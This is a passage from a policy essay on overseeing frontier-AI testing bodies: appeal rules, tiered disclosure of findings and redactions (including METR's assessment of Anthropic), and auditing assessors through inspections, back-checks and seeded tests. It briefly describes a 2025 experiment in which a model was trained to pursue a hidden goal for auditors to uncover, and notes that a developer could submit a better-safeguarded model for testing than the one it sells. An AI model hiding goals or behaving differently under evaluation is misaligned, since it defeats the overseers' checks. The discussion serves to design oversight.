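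There should also be only one retest. Even a model with a true success rate of 13% would pass a retest like this about 42% of the time, and about 80% of the time if the developer could demand three retests and keep the best result. To get another test, the developer should have to show a specific fault, such as a crashed tool or a network with an unrealistic security hole.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer would have no right to such a test and could not appeal an IVO's assessment. The Under Secretary would not have to answer a request for a repeat. These limits are tolerable while developers can release a model without a favorable report. If Congress made a favorable report compulsory, it would need to add an appeal.

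### Which mistakes the rules favor

Every rule for an appeal makes one kind of error likelier.

| Choice | Error it makes likelier | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides afresh | A developer overturns a sound failure on a second try | Measurements and questions of legal power |
| The reviewer defers to the body | A wrong finding survives | Technical choices that the standard leaves to the testers |
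| The decision waits for the appeal | A dangerous model is in use meanwhile | Fines and expulsions |
| The decision applies during the appeal | A safe model loses sales it can't recover | Models not yet released |
| Short deadline | The reviewer upholds what it had no time to check | Retests and narrow disputes |
| Long deadline, or none | A wrong failure outlasts the model's commercial life | Old cases that affect no current model |
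| The developer pays | Small developers accept wrong failures | Further tests without a specific fault |
| The body pays | Large developers appeal sound failures, and some succeed by luck | The first retest |

The biggest difference from finance is in the stay, which suspends a decision during an appeal. Under FINRA's *9370. Application to SEC for Review*, an appeal to the SEC automatically suspends most penalties, though not an order barring someone from the industry. Since June 2025, an expulsion that the Council has upheld is also suspended during SEC review, so the firm stays in business, as FINRA explained in the Federal Register (2025). But suspending a refusal to certify a new model would mean releasing the model, and nobody could recall it if the developer had published the weights. A refusal should therefore stand during the appeal, and the appeal must be decided quickly.

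FINRA's *9311. Appeal by Any Party; Cross-Appeal* lets a hearing officer restrict a broker's activities to protect customers while the penalty is on hold during an appeal. For a model already in use, a testing body could similarly recommend that the public authority keep the model available but turn off its ability to run code until the appeal ends.

A developer could have five days to appeal, the second evaluator 14 days to test, and the panel five days to decide. If a 30-day waiting period started with the finding, the public authority would have six days left. If the evaluator needs longer, the panel should say so publicly and set a new date, because upholding a finding just to meet the deadline would defeat the purpose of the appeal.

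A filing fee that rises with the developer's revenue would discourage routine appeals by large companies without shutting out small ones. The body should refund the fee if the appeal changes the finding.

### Appealing a pass

Suppose a body tests 100 dangerous models and 100 safe ones, and misjudges 10 of each. The developers of all the models that failed then appeal to a reviewer who also misjudges 10% of each kind. The reviewer clears nine of the 10 safe models that failed, but also nine of the 90 dangerous ones, so the number of dangerous models on the market rises from 10 to 19. The reviewer is as accurate as the body, so the harm comes from reviewing only failures.

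Better evidence on appeal, such as a retest four times the size of the original, reduces this problem. Someone also has to be able to challenge a pass. FINRA is a partial precedent, because its enforcement department can appeal to the Council when it loses, and the Council can review a case that nobody appealed. At the next stage, the eCFR's *§ 201.420 Appeal of determinations by self-regulatory organizations* allows only a person "aggrieved" by a penalty or a denial of membership or access to apply.

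The FRONTIER Act would mostly leave an IVO to correct its own mistaken passes. An IVO that concluded its earlier favorable finding was no longer valid would have seven days to report this. State attorneys general who had opted in could challenge excessive redactions and sue a developer that broke its reporting duties, but they could not appeal a favorable assessment. Members of the public could confidentially report a serious safety incident. The Under Secretary would have to review such reports from developers but could decline to review those from the public. People seriously injured in a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

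A public advocate would be the best party to appeal when a model passes. Most US states already have a similar office that represents customers before utility regulators. An AI advocate would have its own budget, engineers with security clearances, and access to every favorable finding before release. It could become ineffective if it challenged every pass or none, so it should publish how many passes it examined and why it appealed the ones it did.

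State attorneys general would be harder for a president or a lab to control, but they are mostly elected politicians, and some might file appeals to get publicity. Requiring several states to join an appeal would filter out some of these cases. The attorneys general would also need experts with security clearances to read the evidence.

Staff who disagree with a pass may know its weaknesses best. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can file a formal dissent. It goes to a panel that includes a member chosen from the employee's suggestions. A testing body could automatically send every written dissent to the advocate, so that a junior tester would not have to bring a case against the boss. The charter should forbid retaliation, even if the dissent is wrong.

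Affected groups have knowledge that testers lack. For instance, a hospital association could point out that real hospitals run older software than the copied network does. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public can effectively challenge decisions about AI only if people can organize, power is divided, and information is available from independent sources. They write mainly about AI companies' decisions, but the same conditions apply here. A patients' group could do little with a formal right of appeal if it had no access to test results. A more practical option would be to let such groups send evidence to the advocate, who would have to answer in writing.

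Developers will object that outside appeals cause delay, expose secrets and invite abuse by rivals. Such abuse has happened in drug regulation. Anyone can petition the FDA, and makers of brand-name drugs have used petitions to slow the approval of cheaper copies. In 2007 Congress barred the FDA from delaying an approval because of a petition unless public health required it. The legal scholars Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found in 2016 that brand-name companies still filed 92% of the petitions covered by that law between 2011 and 2015, and that the FDA granted only 8%.

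A charter can adopt the same rule, so that an outside appeal does not by itself delay a release. After a model passes, the advocate would have five days to identify a specific flaw, such as an untested ability or a change to the model, and could ask the public authority for a short delay. Competitors could send the advocate evidence under their own names, but could not file appeals or see the developer's secrets. With these limits, a flaw discovered on the sixth day might not stop the release, but the advocate should still be able to request a retest after that.

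### When an assessor loses its license

An IVO would lose its business if the government revoked its license, much like an expelled brokerage. The FRONTIER Act would require revocation in several situations, including when an IVO departed from its approved plan in a way that seriously weakened its work, or when technology made its methods obsolete. Expert panels could advise the Under Secretary on revocation, but the bill provides no hearing or appeal for the IVO.

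General administrative law would partly fill this gap. A federal agency must usually give a license holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before starting to revoke the license, although it can skip this step for willful violations or when public safety requires it. The IVO could then ask a court to overturn the revocation as arbitrary. None of this guarantees a hearing before someone other than the Under Secretary, or a decision soon enough to keep the IVO's staff from leaving for other jobs.

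If an IVO had only a weak right to appeal the loss of its license, it could be afraid to report an unwelcome finding about a company with friends in the administration. But a slow appeal that automatically delayed revocation would let a careless IVO keep passing dangerous models. The Under Secretary could therefore immediately stop the IVO from taking new work, while an independent panel decided within 30 days whether to revoke its license. Developers could submit evidence but not start a case, because a developer that had just failed an assessment would have an obvious motive to retaliate.

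The charter also has to settle what happens to the IVO's earlier findings. If they all lapsed at once, developers that had done nothing wrong would lack a valid assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, when a certifier loses its status, most of its certificates remain valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that there is no risk and another certifier takes responsibility. Nine months is too long for frontier models, and a new assessor should recheck the most dangerous ones within weeks.

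### Signs that appeals are failing

A panel that never reverses a finding raises the same doubt as a public authority that never uses its veto, but a few cases can't settle that doubt. A panel with a true reversal rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of upholding 20 findings in a row. The panel's written reasons are better evidence. A panel that never orders a retest and repeats the testing body's wording is probably deferring too much.

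If the panel constantly reverses findings, the testers may be careless or the panel may favor developers. A third evaluator could retest some of the models whose failing results the panel overturned. If most fail again, the panel is probably at fault, but if most pass, the body should fix its tests before it issues more findings.

A testing body that is short of money might settle a dispute by withdrawing a finding in exchange for a promise of better safeguards, and a developer in a hurry might accept an unjustified restriction to get its model released. Either settlement can hide the problem, and other developers learn nothing about what the standard requires. The charter should allow a settlement only if the panel approves it and the body publishes the original result, the changes to the model, and the result of a new test.

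## Deciding who sees what

Nobody can check a finding without seeing the evidence behind it, but some of that evidence would be dangerous or unfair to publish. The usual compromise is graduated transparency, in which the public, regulators and cleared reviewers each see a different amount. A charter has to specify what each group receives, who decides what to withhold, and when the secrecy ends. If it leaves those choices to the developer, the public may get a conclusion that no outsider can verify.

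### Why full disclosure and full secrecy both fail

In the invented hospital case, a model broke into copies of hospital networks in 52 of 400 attempts. If the testing body published its whole record, attackers could read the commands that worked, and other developers could train their models on the test tasks. If the record included the developer's explanation of how it detects misuse, criminals would learn how to avoid detection, and rivals might learn how the company builds its models. Developers that expected this would tell the testers as little as they could.

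If the body published nothing, hospitals would not know to take precautions, and no outsider could point out that the copied networks had a flaw that real ones lack. Secrecy would also hide the body's mistakes and any favors it did for a developer. Publishing only the word "failed" would not be much better, because readers couldn't tell whether the model succeeded 13% of the time or 60%.

The public and an attacker mostly need different information. The success rate, the limit and the model version reveal almost nothing about how to break into a hospital. Deciding what to publish is harder when the conclusion itself would help an attacker. For example, anyone who reads that a model can help someone grow a particular pathogen also learns which pathogen to try. The public version could say "biological weapons" and leave out the pathogen's name.

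### What each tier receives

| Tier | What it must receive | What the body may hold back | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The conclusion, the numbers and their uncertainty, the developer's reply, and a description of everything withheld | Working attack methods, current test tasks, trade secrets | When the finding becomes final |
| Public authority and legislature | The full report; the authority also gets all the records | From legislators, working attack methods | At once for the authority; on request for a committee |
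| Cleared outside reviewers | The full record, and enough access to repeat part of the test | Other developers' secrets, unless the finding relies on them | Before publication |
| The developer | The draft and the evidence about its own model | Unused test tasks, rivals' data, the names of confidential sources | Before the finding becomes final |

A cleared reviewer is someone the body has vetted and bound to confidentiality. Reviewers need a government security clearance only for classified material. The body will need finer levels of access for its own staff. The evaluator METR (2026) uses six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. But a charter with six tiers for outsiders would produce frequent arguments about which one applied.

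Every version of the hospital finding would open with the same sentence, such as "This model exceeded the 10% limit for attacks on hospital networks and does not pass."

| Reader | How the finding continues |
|---|---|
| The public | "It succeeded in 52 of 400 attempts (13%), and 51 successes are enough to fail. The 95% interval is about 10% to 17%. The developer says that the copied networks were too easy, and its reply is attached. This version omits 14 pages on attack methods and two on the developer's monitoring. An outside reviewer has read them and agrees that they support the finding. They are due for release on March 1." |
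| Public authority and legislature | "The model usually got in through outdated remote-access software that many hospitals still use. An older model, already on sale, may have the same ability. One of the five testers agrees with the developer about the networks, and that tester's dissent is attached." |
| Cleared reviewers | "The record contains the logs of all 400 attempts, each on a different network, with the prompts, the tool settings and 11 abandoned runs. Please repeat at least 40 attempts and state whether the withheld pages support the finding." |
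| The developer | "The logs of the 52 successes are attached. Your cleared experts may also inspect the networks. The appeal has ended, but you may submit an improved model for a new test." |

The public authority should warn hospitals about the outdated software before the public version of the finding appears. Such a finding can also move share prices, so the body should publish it at a fixed hour, and nobody who sees it early should be allowed to trade on it.

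### What the FRONTIER Act would publish

The U.S. House bill would give a developer 30 days to publish its copy of an assessor's report. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. In the public copy, it would have to describe the kind of material it had removed and justify the redactions. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could see the unredacted report and its supporting material on request.

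If a redaction looked too broad, the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could dispute it, and the Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether it was allowed. Nobody else could start a dispute, so a hospital association or a journalist would have to ask one of these officials to act. The assessor that wrote the report could refer an improper redaction to the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general as a violation, but could not start a dispute itself. The bill leaves unclear whether state attorneys general would see the full report. One provision lets them opt in to receive assessment reports, while another has the developer send them the redacted copy. If they get only the redacted copy, they will have to challenge redactions without knowing what was removed.

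The Freedom of Information Act normally lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. The bill would exempt the reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives. The act already protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so the new exemption would matter most for other material, such as an embarrassing account of poor management. One argument for the exemption is that staff will speak more openly to an assessor if a records request can't reveal what they said. Exempting only the interview notes would meet most of that concern, because the developer would have to provide the report anyway.

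The publication duty also covers only the regular reports. If an assessor withdrew a favorable finding, it would tell the Under Secretary and the developer, but nobody would have to tell the public, and the outdated finding could stay on the developer's website. The assessor's opinion on whether the developer had fixed a weakness would go unpublished too. Congress could close both gaps by applying the 30-day rule to every report and opinion, and by requiring a public notice within a day or two when an assessor withdraws a favorable finding.

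A charter should also let anyone challenge a redaction. A small panel should combine duplicate challenges, reject frivolous ones and rule on the rest. If the panel rules against a redaction, the developer should have a few days to restore the text. The bill has no such deadline, although a developer that published an improperly redacted report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

### The FDA's rejection letters

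The bill would leave the public summary to the developer. Drug regulation shows how companies may use such freedom. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. For decades it generally kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients relied on the company's press release, if there was one.

In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 such letters with what the companies had announced. In 11 cases the company had issued no press release. The press releases covered about 14% of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned it.

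The FDA changed its practice in July 2025, when it published more than 200 past letters about products it had since approved. In September it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. It still removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the letters.

It is too early to know whether publication leads companies to submit better applications. A rejection letter is also safer to publish than an AI finding, since it rarely contains information that someone could use to hurt people. But the 2015 comparison is a good reason not to let a developer summarize its own bad result. The assessor should write the public summary, and the developer can publish its reply beside it.

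### Criticism that stays private if the firm fixes it

US audit regulation offers a different model for handling findings about developers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, writes its inspection reports in two parts. It publishes the part on mistakes in particular audits, without naming the clients. The other part contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, such as how it trains and supervises its auditors. By law, those criticisms stay private if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. If it doesn't, the board publishes them, although the firm can first ask the SEC to review the board's decision.

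The arrangement gives a firm a reason to fix problems and may make it more candid with inspectors. Some evidence suggests that firms have reason to fear publication. Albert Nagy, an accounting researcher, found in 2014 that audit firms lost market share after the board published its criticisms of their quality control. But most of these firms were small, and a small firm's clients can usually find another auditor.

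Deloitte is a less encouraging example. In May 2008 the board gave the firm a report suggesting that its culture tolerated audits without enough critical analysis. The board was not satisfied with the firm's response and published the criticism in October 2011, the first time it had done this to one of the four largest firms. Investors had relied on Deloitte's audits for more than three years without knowing about the criticism. The threat of publication had not led the firm to fix the problem to the board's satisfaction in time.

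Researchers can't easily tell how often the bargain works, because the same 12-month rule applies to every inspected firm, which leaves no comparison group whose criticisms were published immediately. Criticisms also stay secret permanently if the firm fixes the problems, so outsiders can't check whether the fixes lasted.

The threat may be weaker still for a leading AI lab, whose customers have few alternatives. Twelve months is also longer than many models stay current. A testing body could use a shorter version for weaknesses in a developer's procedures, such as poor record-keeping. It would announce immediately that it had made a criticism and in what general area, then publish the details after 90 days whether or not the developer had fixed the problem. A developer that had fixed it could say so in the same document. Publishing in either case weakens the reward for a quick repair, but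 lets other developers learn from the mistake. The body should never keep a finding that a model is dangerous private while the developer fixes the problem, because customers and bystanders may need to protect themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For eleven weeks ending in October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the result, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing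 confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. One published measurement, based on Anthropic's version of a benchmark index, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

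That range runs from almost no change to nearly triple the old rate, so the published measurement cannot settle the question by itself. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress down, and infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to make. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second qualified reviewer might have read it differently, but none has reported.

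The contract did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. A developer would have to justify each redaction, but the assessor would not have to tell readers how much its conclusion relied on the redacted material. A charter should require the assessor to publish a signed statement of this, which can be short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a spring 2026 study of four companies, opens by stating that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

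METR has worked under weaker terms. Anthropic could have vetoed an entire October review of another risk report, though it made no redactions, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. If a company used such a veto, the public might never learn that the review existed, so a charter should forbid such vetoes.

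Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends limited publication by arguing that some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them report their conclusions. That access exposed a problem that public readers could not have found. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version gave a central estimate slightly under a factor of two, which Anthropic suspected was too high, but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low but finds it plausible that they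 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public version left readers more confident than Anthropic was, though the two versions did not flatly contradict each other. Tiers may contain different amounts of evidence, but the conclusion and its uncertainty should be the same in all of them.

### Whether legislators can keep a secret

The redactions have also caused a dispute with the British Parliament. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this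 a trade-off. In a reply with the same title that day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a company can have a good reason not to publish something and still show it privately to a committee.

Byrne is right about the principle, because a committee does not compete with Anthropic. But the company has some reason to worry about leaks. In December 2018, another Commons committee published internal Facebook emails that a California court had sealed. The committee thought publication was in the public interest, and parliamentary privilege protected it.

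A charter could let legislators read a full report in a secure room, with cleared staff to explain it, but not take copies. It should name the committees that have this right, because giving it to "the legislature" would soon let hundreds of people read the report. A US statute could easily give the right to committees of Congress. The FRONTIER Act would send Congress emergency orders and anonymized incident information, but not the assessors' reports. Foreign legislatures would have to rely on an agreement. In Britain, for instance, the government's AI Security Institute could read the evidence and brief the parliamentary committee.

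### When a finding becomes classified

Government secrecy is the hardest kind to undo. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, lets US officials classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it. Officials therefore can't classify a private tester's result just because it is alarming. But the result can become classified if the testers use secret government information, such as the classified cyber benchmark that President Trump's June 2 order called for.

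Public testing could gradually become secret. For example, if an agency lends the body one classified task and the body cites the model's performance on it in its written reasons, the whole document becomes classified unless someone separates out the sensitive part. The developer's engineers then can't read why their model failed, and a public advocate can't quote the evidence. Customers may not learn that the model was tested, and foreign regulators are unlikely to rely on a finding they can't see.

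Classification is sometimes justified, such as when a test draws on intelligence about how a hostile government plans its attacks. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but usually only people with access to the information can notice a violation. Outsiders who ask for a document's release can eventually appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. In most of the cases it has decided, the panel has released at least some of what the agency wanted to keep secret. This suggests that agencies often withhold too much at first, but it doesn't show that most secrets are unjustified, because people appeal the refusals they think they can overturn.

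The body should write the unclassified finding first and put classified material in an annex. The public should always learn which model the body tested, the general danger, the result, and any restriction that followed. If the result makes no sense without the annex, a reviewer from outside the agency with a security clearance should read the annex and publish an opinion on whether it supports the finding. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer cite "national security" to redact material that no official has classified. Unless an official confirms such a redaction within a few days, the text should go back in.

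### Publishing the method and a score

Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, proposes a simpler, two-layer arrangement for private firms that check whether AI systems comply with the law. The firms would disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and each client would receive a compact certificate or score.

The first layer lets outsiders criticize a method without seeing any company's secrets, and the second lets buyers compare products quickly. The proposal would suit a market with many firms checking many ordinary AI systems, where few buyers would read a long report.

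A score leaves out too much about a frontier model. The model in the hospital case would get the same "fail" as one that broke in every time. A score also doesn't show that the testers disagreed or that the conclusion relied on withheld evidence. METR's assessment was far more detailed than a score, but outsiders still can't verify its central judgment. The two layers would make a good front page for the public tier, as long as they are backed by the longer finding, the public authority and the cleared reviewers.

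### Ending the secrecy

Most of the information a testing body withholds becomes less sensitive over time. Developers fix weaknesses in their safeguards, testers retire tasks, and a rival gains little from last year's training methods. The charter should give every redaction an end date, so that anyone who wants the information withheld for longer has to request an extension.

Software security has a well-tested model for disclosing flaws. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the fix. In July 2025 it also began a trial in which it announces within a week that it has reported a flaw, naming the product and the deadline but giving no details. Makers took an average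 of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. The deadline may not explain all of that improvement, but it clearly did not stop companies from fixing flaws.

These limits could be a starting point for AI findings:

| Withheld material | Default release | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| A way around a safeguard | 30 days after the fix, and no later than 120 days after the developer learns of it | Public authority, 30 days at a time |
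| Test tasks | When the body retires them | Nobody |
| Trade secrets | After one year | Redaction panel, if the developer shows that a rival would still benefit |
| Classified annex | Review after one year | The official who classified it, with a cleared reviewer's opinion |
| Instructions for building a weapon | No automatic release; review every two years | Not applicable |

The one-year review of a classified annex is much stricter than the 2009 order. Under that order, information normally stays classified for ten years if the official can't name an earlier date, and by then the model would be long obsolete. If a developer has published a model's weights, it can't fix the copies already downloaded, so the public authority may need to extend the first limit until likely victims have improved their defenses.

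An end date for secrecy achieves little if officials renew the secrecy automatically. The US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret for national security. Each order normally expires after a year unless an agency decides it is still needed, yet more than 5,000 orders are in force, many of them decades old. Each renewal should therefore require fresh reasons and a different reviewer from the last.

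Finally, the body should publish counts of what it withholds, including whole documents as well as redacted passages. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages that the public version omitted. A count of redactions would have missed a separate unpublished document that METR also received, which contained an internal review and some results of the company's monitoring.

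Every six months, the body should report:

- how many findings it issued, and how many it delayed or withheld entirely
- how many passages and whole documents it withheld, on what ground, and at whose request
- how many conclusions depended mainly on evidence that the public can't see
- how many redactions people challenged, how many the panel reversed, and how many end dates it extended

The third count matters most. If it rises while the tests stay the same, the body should explain why, and a reviewer with security clearance should check a random sample of the withheld evidence. A sudden increase in national-security redactions after a finding that embarrassed the government would justify the same check.

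## Auditing the auditor

A testing body can be independent, follow fair procedures and publish as much as it safely can, and still be bad at finding dangerous models. Readers can't tell from a well-written finding whether the test behind it works, so someone has to check the body itself, along with any private assessors it hires or the government licenses. Reviewing credentials and paperwork is easiest, while measuring accuracy takes access to models and a lot of computing.

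### Six kinds of check

| Check | What the checker does | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or accreditation | Reviews staff, methods and ownership before work starts | Unqualified assessors and conflicts of interest | Poor work afterwards |
| Inspection of files | Reads the records of finished assessments | Skipped steps and conclusions without evidence | A bad test that the assessor carried out properly |
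| Back-check | Has another team repeat part of the work | Careless or invented measurements | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Seeded test | Gives the assessor a model whose correct result the checker already knows | How often the assessor misses a danger or raises a false alarm | Dishonesty, if the assessor recognizes the test |
| Performance audit | Has the legislature's auditor examine the whole program | Weak supervision, delays and waste | Errors in a particular finding |
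| Liability | Lets injured people sue | Negligence that caused harm | Anything that hasn't hurt anyone yet |

Suppose an assessor tests models on the copied hospital networks with an outdated scanning tool and passes models that a real attacker could use. Licensing would miss the problem because the tool was current at the time, and an inspection would miss it because the logs are complete. A second team with the same tool would probably get the same result. A seeded test would expose the problem, because the checker would already know that the model could break in. If the assessor had invented its logs, a back-check would be more likely to catch it, as in Gujarat.

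The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for licensing, repeat assessments and a narrow kind of performance audit, but not for seeded tests. Any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. These auditors would need relevant expertise and could have no financial interest in the developer, but unlike other auditors under the bill, they would not need a license or any other government approval. They would have to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches", which hardly exist for AI.

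### Inspecting the files

In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the advocacy group Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected those firms for more than 20 years. Its staff choose some of a firm's audits, mostly risky ones, and read the files. The most serious kind of deficiency means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the client's accounts may still have been correct.

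The share of reviewed audits in which inspectors found such deficiencies rose from 29% in 2020 to 34% in 2021, 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023. It fell to 39% in 2024, and to 20% at the four largest firms. Rates differed widely between firms in the 2023 inspections, with 18% at PwC and 86% at BDO.

Those figures can identify a weak firm, but they don't show whether auditing improved. Audits may have got worse after 2020, or inspectors may have become stricter or chosen riskier files. An AI testing body's inspectors should therefore choose some files at random and report those results separately, so that the rate can be compared from year to year.

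Researchers have found better evidence that inspections help. For years some countries kept PCAOB inspectors out, even though local firms audited companies listed in the United States. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared those firms with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the accounts more. Both studies used indirect measures, because nobody has a full list of the false accounts that auditors missed.

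Inspection works only if the firm can't predict which files the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of its audits due for inspection, through former PCAOB employees it had hired and one who still worked there. Its staff reviewed those audits again and revised some of the files. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An AI assessor could give the public authority a digital fingerprint of its records on the day it issues a finding, so that the authority could detect any later change.

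### The certifier that announced its visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP paid, had approved the company's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand. TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records, which might have shown what silicone PIP was buying, and it didn't test the implants.

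French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then at least 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device broke the rules. Later that year, Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, but a French appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

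PIP's certifier had a license and inspected documents, but nobody checked the product that patients received. An AI developer could likewise submit a model with strong safeguards for testing and sell a version with weaker ones. The testing body should buy access through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer, and repeat some of the tests. The charter needs to authorize this because a developer's terms of service may forbid it.

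Europe tightened its rules after the scandal. From 2013, certifiers had to make surprise visits, and joint teams of European and national experts began reassessing the certifiers. A stricter regulation took effect in May 2021 and required every certifier of medical devices to qualify again. Europe had about 80 of them when the scandal broke, but only 20 had qualified when the regulation took effect, and about 50 had by the end of 2024.

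Some certifiers probably deserved to be removed, and Brexit removed the British ones, but the shortage caused problems. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules, and certifiers had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to keep useful devices on the market. An AI regulator might have only three assessors at first, so it should let existing assessors keep working under supervision while they requalify.

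### Why real cases are too few

Suppose an assessor misses 10% of the models that are over the limit. A checker who correctly retests one such model has a 10% chance of finding a miss. Twelve independent checks have a 72% chance of finding at least one miss (1 − 0.9^12), and 29 checks have a 95% chance.

| Share of over-limit models the assessor misses | Chance that 12 checks catch at least one miss | Chance that 29 checks do | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
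|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 72% | 95% | 29 |
| 20% | 93% | More than 99% | 14 |

Each of those checks requires a model that is actually over the limit, and nobody knows in advance which models are. Suppose one model in ten is over, and the assessor wrongly passes 10% of those and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would pass 810 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones, so one pass in 82 would be wrong. A checker who retested passes at random would need to retest about 245 for a 95% chance of finding a mistake. If six labs each released four major models a year, that would take more than a decade.

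Back-checking would also be expensive. METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website. At that price, 29 retests would cost $11.6 million and 245 would cost $98 million, before salaries, though a retest might cost more or less than the investigation did. OpenAI gave METR the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one behind the attack. A regular back-checking program should buy its own computing, so that a lab can't end the checks by withdrawing free credits.

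Back-checks are still worth doing, because even a few can deter an assessor from inventing results. But they can't measure how often a careful assessor misses a danger.

### Seeded tests

The checker can avoid the shortage by making models that are over the limit. Medical regulators already test laboratories in a similar way. US clinical laboratories receive samples whose contents are known to the sender, usually five at a time, three times a year. For most tests they must get at least 80% right, and they may not send the samples to another laboratory for help.

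The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has used false applications in the same way. For a 2010 report on Energy Star, the government label for efficient appliances, its investigators invented four companies and submitted 20 fake products. The program approved 15, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock, and the government then began requiring laboratory tests. A review of the program's paperwork might not have shown so clearly how little it checked applications.

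AI researchers have also tried seeded tests. In 2025 a team at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four groups to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model and couldn't see its weights or training data, failed. The experiment was easier than a real assessment because the groups knew the model was hiding something, but it suggests that how much access auditors have matters as well as their skill.

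For the hospital test, the checker could train a model to break into copied networks and run thousands of attempts to measure its true success rate. That rate should be well above the 10% limit. If an assessor runs 100 trials and fails any model with 16 or more successes, even careful work would often pass a model with a true rate of 15% by chance. A model with a true rate of 30% would pass less than once in 1,000 tests, so a pass would almost certainly mean that something was wrong with the assessor's work.

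The checker also has to include safe models, since otherwise an assessor could get a perfect score by failing every model. The seeded models must differ from one another, because 29 copies with the same flaw would amount to little more than one test.

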